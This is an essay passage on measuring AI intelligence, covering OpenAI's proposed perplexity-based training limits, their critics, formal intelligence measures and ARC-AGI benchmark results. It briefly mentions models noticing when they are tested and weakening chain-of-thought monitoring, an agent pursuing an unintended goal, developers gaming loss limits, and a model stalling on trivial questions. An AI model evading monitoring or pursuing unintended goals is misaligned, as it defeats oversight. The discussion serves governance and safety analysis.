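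Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He also expects that by then today's main methods of checking models, including chain-of-thought monitoring, will work less well, and that models will notice more often when they are being tested or trained. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Other limits would follow the first.

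Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the company's most important publication in a while. Outside OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural quantity to track and limit. Her colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a limit on perplexity to one on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would cover such gains if they made the model a better predictor, whether people or machines found them.

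The proposal is weakest in linking a model's loss to what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is dangerous, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what new capabilities will appear at the next levels, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is a reason to slow down before reaching those levels, and loss at least gives developers a number to stop at. But the uncertainty also means that 0.70 is not a known danger point, since a harmful ability could appear above it or well below it.

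### How fast the loss is falling

How soon a limit would matter depends on how fast pretraining loss is falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The ratio between the rates depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

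An alarming explanation for the bend in METR's chart is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR had just reported was happening at Anthropic. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then use its accumulated computing power for a series of larger training runs. While gw does not claim to know this is true, gw considers it the default explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

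Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR found, from the curve Anthropic published in December, that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This is what one would expect if part of OpenAI's jump was recovery from its own delay. That recovery doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

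Part of the bend could come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. One of his reasons is that OpenAI tests on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, got similar results for 19 open-weight models whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. This weakens the objection about code, though he could not test OpenAI's models.

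Epoch's capability index and METR's own show no matching bend. In a research note on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR say they would have expected one if loss were closely tied to intelligence. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning at greater length before they answer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between improving it and reducing loss has varied across OpenAI's models. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the suggestion is right, a sevenfold change in how fast one ingredient improves doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the speed of overall progress.

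### More capability at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

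His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

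GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI's own index gives o1 almost the same score, 142.7, and 15 points on that index is about a year of progress by the best models. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

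Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by how they arrange training or format the evaluation. They already have a motive to make models look strong on benchmarks, and a limit would give them a motive to make models look weak. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise perplexity with little harm to the abilities people care about. For instance, making all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities less extreme would raise its loss without changing its first choice at any step. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable the model was, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Davidmanheim answers that a base model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, although he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset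 would be trivial.

The third objection is that a cap would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan's concern has some merit because a model can learn to pursue a goal its developers didn't mean to reward, as the coin-collecting agent did. A cap might slow the growth of general knowledge and speed up the part of training that shapes what a model tries to achieve.

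Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Using open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on better prediction (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly if a cap made later training the only way to improve. Companies would then probably put more money and staff into later training, and the slowdown would be smaller than his estimate. He adds that halving the pace would still be better than nothing, and might be the right amount.

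Kaplan would use several measures together, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second and third are closer to the reasons for wanting a limit, but they are harder to measure. Pachocki already speaks of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two men disagree less about whether to set shared limits than about how far those limits can rely on loss.

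### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss in the same way, and at present they don't. The program that cuts text into tokens is a tokeniser, and each company has its own. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose two companies' models process the same passage:

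| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 25 | 40 |
| Loss per token | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Total loss | 25 | 25 |

Both models compress the passage to about 36 bits, so they predict it equally well. But a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B, while Company A would be well within it.

*The weighted perplexity benchmark* makes a simple correction by multiplying a model's loss per token by its number of tokens and dividing by the number that a reference tokeniser produces for the same text. For Company B this gives 40 × 0.625 / 25 = 1.0, the same as for Company A. Several OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment would not be hard and that Pachocki had not been making a detailed proposal. The objection therefore applies only to a limit set without such an adjustment. But companies also test on different text, and Kaplan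 says that only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the values. A common limit would need a common test text that none of the companies had used in training.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own chart. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. Some of the flat stretch before 2026 would then be an artefact of the tokeniser change, and the later acceleration would be less than sevenfold.

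### What a model does with its predictions

Even a perfectly comparable loss would describe only the base model. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. The loss is the same whether a company puts the base model into a chat window or into an agent that runs commands on a server, and whether it runs one copy or a million. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with an API key, the credential that lets a program use an online service.

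A model's loss doesn't show what its goals are either. Two developers could start from one base model and train one version to refuse to help with cyberattacks and the other to carry them out. Both versions would have the same pretraining loss. Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, but a base model's loss directly measures only prediction. Falling loss is evidence for the first step of the argument for danger, that AI far more intelligent than people is feasible. It provides little evidence about the second, because influence over the world also depends on tools, permissions and how many AIs there are, and almost none about the third, which concerns goals.

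A limit on loss would also let research continue. Stein-Perlman worries that companies would keep accumulating better methods while they waited, and that capability could jump if someone stole those methods or the limit ended. Caputo (2025) pointed out similar problems with laws aimed at the scale of pretraining in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when companies began turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pachocki's proposal allows for some of this, since developers could lift a limit only once they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour, but measuring loss could not establish whether they had them.

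## General problem-solving: reaching goals and learning new skills

Skill at prediction is useful to an agent only if the agent uses it, so many researchers instead define intelligence by the results an agent achieves. General problem-solving is the ability to reach goals, or to learn to reach them, across many kinds of task. A system can have the first ability without the second. For example, a company can make a system succeed at a task by training it on thousands of similar examples, but the system may still fail at a task that nobody foresaw.

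### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, began work with their colleague Cliff Shaw on a program called the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If an obstacle prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method to it.

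One of its puzzles concerned a monkey in a room with a box and some bananas that hung out of reach. The monkey is too low, and climbing on the box would fix that. But the box is in the wrong place, so the program sets a goal of moving it, and then another of getting the monkey to the box. The monkey can simply walk there, which completes the plan. It walks to the box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs up and takes them.

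By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had used the program on eleven kinds of problem, including logic proofs, integrals and puzzles about moving stacked discs. The program was general because its method stayed the same while the facts about each task changed. But people had to supply those facts by choosing how to describe the situation, listing the possible actions, and drawing up a table of which actions reduce which differences. Much of the difficulty of a new problem lies in this preparation. A person who sees the room for the first time notices without help that height is the problem and that the box would hold a monkey's weight. The program also did not learn from one puzzle to the next, and when a problem allowed many moves at each step, there were soon too many possible sequences for it to search.

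### Success across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define machine intelligence without using people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they condensed many earlier definitions into one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is anything that takes in an agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a market. The rewards define the goal, so this is a form of instrumental intelligence. Their formula is

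intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The sum covers every environment a program can generate.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits.

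| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Specialist's success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Generalist's success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The generalist's total is 0.4/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.45. The specialist scores higher despite failing completely in two of the three environments. If the weights were reversed, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist 0.60.

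Such a reversal could easily happen because the length of a program depends on the language. A maze takes one line in a language with a built-in command for mazes and many lines in a language without one. Mathematicians usually treat this as harmless because a program in one language can run in another with a translator, so the two lengths differ by no more than the translator's length. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, the length is an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

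In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any fixed pattern of behaviour a computer could follow, however foolish, scores close to the maximum under some choice of the language used to describe environments. Such a language gives very short descriptions to environments that reward the behaviour and punish any departure from it. For example, an agent that never does anything scores highly if nearly all the weight falls on environments where any action permanently ends all reward. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, can score close to the minimum when the scoring uses a different language from the one that defines AIXI's beliefs. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

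This is awkward for intelligence realism, which needs a ranking that does not depend on a choice of convention. One could exclude Leike and Hutter's languages as contrived and require a language that gives short descriptions to the kinds of environment people actually meet, but human interests would then decide the weights, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. As with benchmark scores, only an agent that does better in every environment keeps its lead under any choice of weights.

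The preference for simple environments also needs a justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The preference seems backwards for judging danger. A national power grid probably takes millions of bits to describe, so the ability to take one over would add almost nothing to an agent's score, while skill at trivial games would add a great deal.

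The score also can't be calculated exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires checking every shorter program, and some of those run forever, so no one can be sure whether they will eventually produce it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the right answer, but no one can tell how close it is. They built a rough substitute that runs agents on a random sample of short programs and averages their rewards. Leike (2016), in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that with suitably symmetric weights, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half, which at least provides a fixed point on the scale.

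### Optimisation power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target an agent can hit. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent brought about.

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Ten books can be arranged on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, one of which is alphabetical. A robot whose goal is alphabetical order, and which achieves it, has hit a target of one in 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. If it only achieves an order that ranks among the best thousandth, it has hit a target of about 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target.

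A measure of optimisation in bits includes everything that helped the agent, so good equipment can raise the score as much as good thinking. A thief who opens a safe with a stolen six-digit code has found one combination in a million, which is about 20 bits, and a thief who deduces the code gets the same score. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains, which takes account of the resources an agent uses. The score also depends on which outcomes one counts as possible. A tidy bookshelf represents many more bits if the possible outcomes include all the ways of leaving the books on the floor.

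Optimisation power is closer than a test score to what people fear from AI, because it measures effects on the world. But defining intelligence this way makes influence part of what "intelligent" means, as Carlsmith's use of "powerful" does. Doubts about whether an AI could have that influence therefore become doubts about the first step of the argument for danger, that such an AI is feasible.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

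David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning, and the two results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, a program sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a fourth. One rule predicts that the last digit will repeat, and another predicts that it will change. Of the 16 possible four-digit sequences, the first rule is right in eight and the second is right in the other eight. Any other rule is also right in eight, as is a coin toss on average.

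Critics of general intelligence cite this result. François Chollet, the AI researcher whose own definition comes up below, used it in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. But giving every sequence equal weight describes a world in which the past carries no information about the future, and not even people could learn anything there. In the actual world, objects tend to stay where they are and causes resemble each other from one day to the next, so a method that exploits such regularities can beat its rivals on nearly every problem anyone will meet, while doing worse on patternless problems that nobody has.

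The theorems show that every learner needs some assumption about its world. Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments matter more, and their measure can rank agents because it weights environments unequally. But the theorems don't limit how broad a useful assumption can be or cap ability at the human level. A machine could start from the same assumptions as a person and use them far better.

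### LeCun and Hassabis on whether anyone is general

A public dispute in December 2025 concerned the same point. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. We are good at handling the physical world and other people, but poor at chess compared with a computer. In his view, we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine the problems we can't solve.

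Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. He also thought it remarkable that such a brain had invented chess and airliners at all.

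LeCun replied with a calculation based on the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a yes-or-no judgement about what someone sees is a function of a million bits, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. A complete description of the brain's connections would take roughly 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains are possible. Brains can therefore carry out only a vanishingly small share of these functions.

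The calculation is correct, but almost all the functions it counts are as patternless as the sequences in the no-free-lunch example, and no physical computer could store a typical one either. LeCun conceded that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. Both men agree that people can learn many things but not everything. Their choice of words doesn't affect what an AI could do to people if it had the same range as a person and more skill within that range.

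LeCun's later work confirms that he was not predicting weak AI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he and three colleagues propose replacing "AGI" as a goal with systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They expect specialised systems to achieve this, and they emphasise adapting to new tasks over having a fixed list of skills. This goal is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, so LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists gives little reason for comfort. The difference in form might matter, though, because many specialised systems would be easier to license, test and switch off separately than one system that does everything.

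### Chollet's definition

LeCun's emphasis on adapting has a more exact counterpart in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill with hand-written rules or unlimited training data. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and have no way to begin learning draughts. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out several refinements, the formula is

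intelligence ≈ average over tasks of: difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning.

Suppose three systems reach the same standard at a new game, and the difficulty is 1. The first starts with 10 units of prior knowledge and needs 10 units of practice, so it scores 1/(10 + 10), or 0.05. The second also starts with 10 units of knowledge but needs 990 units of practice, so it scores 0.001. The third needs only 10 units of practice, but it also scores 0.001 because its programmers built in 990 units of knowledge about games of this kind. A test of skill would rate all three equally, and a test that measured only the practice needed would rate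 the first and third equally.

Chollet's full formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it too depends on the choice of language, and nobody can calculate it exactly. But he accepts that a measure of intelligence always applies to some range of tasks, and he recommends the human range rather than every possible environment. For a fair comparison, people and machines should then face tasks that need only knowledge both can have. He suggests what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals.

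### From grid puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet built a test on these principles and published it with the definition. Each puzzle in the test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one is of limited help with the next. AI systems did poorly on the test for about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing power.

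The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses rules that are harder to combine and apply. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the released o3 scored 3%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, also runs a yearly competition with tight limits on computing. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports that the best of that year's 1,455 teams scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026 the puzzles were close to solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's result of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

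The 2026 competition produced almost as high a score without a frontier model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% on puzzles the organisers had kept hidden, and that three other teams passed 85%. Chen won the test's first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Entries run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles for such systems, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

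ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. To get 100%, an agent must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline, so it can score low by using too many actions as well as by failing levels.

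### Standard and adapted set-ups

A single model can get two very different scores on this test, because the score also depends on its "harness". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, explains that a harness is the software around a model, which sets its tools, what information it keeps between requests, and how it handles a long history. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and passes on only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls a "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

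The table combines figures from Zeng and colleagues, Faisal, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2% | |
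| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3, the first perfect score by any model. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but these scores should not be compared directly because the first came from the adapted set-up and the second from the standard one. Within the standard set-up, the best score still rose eightfold in less than two months.

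GPT-6 Astra's higher-scoring run was also cheaper. In the standard set-up, lowering its reasoning effort raised the cost, because poorer play takes more actions and each action requires another paid request to the model. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. Memory mattered more than effort. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, as Constantin points out. That is 34 points above its best result without the adapter.

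OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a long-standing mathematical conjecture but do so badly at simple games. Turning on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed histories, tripled the score. With the official harness, no frontier model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

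A common interface makes sense for ranking companies' models, but the adapted set-up is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapted set-up is also the better guide to capability, since anyone who deploys a model for profit or for harm will set it up well.

Some harnesses do more than restore memory. Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, directs a model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the models' weights, Schema reached 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had previously scored 13.33% on those games. The team reran the weakest games and kept the better score, which raised the results somewhat. Under Chollet's account, such a harness counts as prior knowledge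 from people, much like the tables Newell and Simon wrote for their program, although it supplies a method of enquiry rather than facts about any one game. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar on its own. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

Good scaffolding can also make up for a smaller model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an offline system on an open model and ran it for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents tried short sequences of actions and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses for later use. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This is in the range of the large models' standard scores and took a tiny fraction of the computing power, though ARC Prize tests those models on different games.

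### Whose experience counts

ARC Prize defines AGI, in the spirit of Chollet's paper, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The leading models already learn more efficiently than people if we count only experience inside the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On the 25 public games, GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's release.

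But Chollet's formula divides by everything relevant that a system knew or saw beforehand, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure that. Developers train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, along with large numbers of practice problems. People also bring a lot of background to a game, from evolution and years of handling objects. Nobody has measured how much of this training or background is relevant to an ARC game, so by Chollet's definition GPT-6 Astra could be more intelligent than a person or far less intelligent.

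Small models that start with almost no knowledge are better evidence about the quantity he defined. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a model that learns from ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It also scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Frontier models score much higher, but their scores reflect enormous preparation as well as efficient learning, so the small models' scores come closer to measuring the learning alone.

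The amount of preparation a system needed probably matters less for assessing danger than Chollet's formula suggests. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has computers for. A guard containing one of those copies has to worry about how quickly it can learn an unfamiliar security system, regardless of how much training it needed beforehand. The amount of training matters more for forecasts. If models need vast amounts of data to become good at anything, progress should be slower in work that leaves few records, such as skilled manual trades or running secretive organisations. A lack of records would not hold back efficient learners in the same way.

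### Claims about what models lack

The ARC-AGI record supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that failures are poor evidence of a missing ability. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much of the field into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. ARC Prize (2025) wrote in its review of that year's competition that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". In spring 2026, ARC Prize analysed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three systematic kinds of error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presents these errors as the explanation for scores below 1%, but by September a model had scored 99.9%.

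The errors were real, and the newer models are better, but part of the earlier failure came from the test set-up, which discarded the models' reasoning after every move. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also have seemed unable to plan. Reasoning training, better memory and writing down rules as programs are all ideas of a sort, so one can still defend the call for new ideas. The view that language models were a detour is harder to defend, because every large model in the table was developed from one.

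High scores are not strong evidence that a system can solve problems in general. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the model's ability to build explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had advocated for years, but he called it an open question how robust that ability is. He expected trouble in open-ended work where answers are hard to check. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra ran into such trouble when Theo Browne, a software developer, asked it to translate a large program into another language. After seven days it had made no improvements, and it had slowed the program down by 56% by focusing too narrowly on an instruction to make it smaller, 凤凰网 reports. Claude Opus had finished the job in under two weeks. On another project, Astra stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files a component should write to, and waited for an answer.

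TecStudio adds that the model scored the same as its predecessor on an index of coding agents. An OpenAI employee blamed part of the early criticism on testers who had used a version from before the final changes. Mowshowitz still found that most users disliked the released model. He attributed its weakness to low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Every ARC game has a hidden goal, and the player gets confirmation on reaching it, whereas work for a client often has no fixed goal and no such confirmation. Difficulty working out what people want is a narrower gap than an absence of reasoning, but it is less reassuring, since a capable agent that misjudges what people want is one of the things we would expect to see if the argument for danger were right.

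ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap". According to Faisal, the organisers accept that AI can work through open mathematical problems once someone has stated them formally, and they want tasks that demand a new idea. If models do badly on the test at first, the experience of 2026 suggests trying them with their memory intact before concluding that they can't invent.

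## Ecological intelligence: fit between an agent and its surroundings

Some psychologists and biologists define intelligence ecologically, as how well an agent's ways of acting fit the structure of its environment. Under this definition, nobody can say how intelligent an agent is without naming an environment. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on unfamiliar games but did poor work for some of its users, so how intelligent an agent seems can depend on where it is working.

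### Simon's scissors

Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the mind, with its limited time, memory and knowledge, and the other is the structure of the environment. Studying one blade can't explain how scissors cut. Similarly, a rule of thumb that looks foolish in isolation may work well because it fits some regularity in the environment where people use it.

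Simon's best-known example is an ant whose path across a beach is so irregular that it seems to require a complicated mind. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that the ant is quite simple and that the complexity of its path largely reflects the ground it crosses. If a very simple imaginary ant would take much the same path across the same beach, the real ant needs no complicated plan.

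Philosophers who think that minds extend beyond the skull later used Simon's ant as an example. But *Models of Environment* (2016) points out that Simon still cared about an agent's inner workings, because they stay the same when the agent moves and so help explain its behaviour everywhere. An AI model's weights likewise stay the same whether it is playing a game or working on a company's server, so some of its behaviour in one setting should help us predict its behaviour in the other.

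### Take-the-best

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a research programme on how reasoning depends on the structure of the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a rule of thumb, or heuristic, "ecologically rational" to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment. They judge a heuristic by its speed, its accuracy in the real world and how little information it needs, and they don't require it to obey the laws of logic or probability.

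Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for choosing between two options. Suppose someone wants to know which of two German cities is larger and has several cues, such as whether each city has a top football team or a university.

1. Rank the cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer when the two cities differ on it.
2. Check the most valid cue for both cities.
3. If the cities differ, choose the one that the cue favours and stop.
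4. If they don't differ, go on to the next cue, and guess if no cues are left.

If the football cue has the highest validity and only the first city has a team, the rule picks the first city, even if the second has a university, an airport and a trade fair. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, instead weights every cue and adds them up.

Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison of such methods on 20 real data sets. Collins, in *Model complexity*, mentions school dropout rates and fish fertility among the subjects. An average of 7.7 cues were available.

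| Method | Cues used | Correct when fitting known data | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting cues for and against, with equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Trying cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was two points better on the data used to fit it and three points worse on new cases. The likely reason is overfitting. A method with many adjustable weights partly fits accidents of the sample, which don't recur. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes this as a trade-off between bias, the error from a rule too rigid to match the true pattern, and variance, the error from a rule so flexible that its answers change from one small sample to the next. Ignoring information usually adds bias but reduces variance, which can lower the total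 error when data are scarce.

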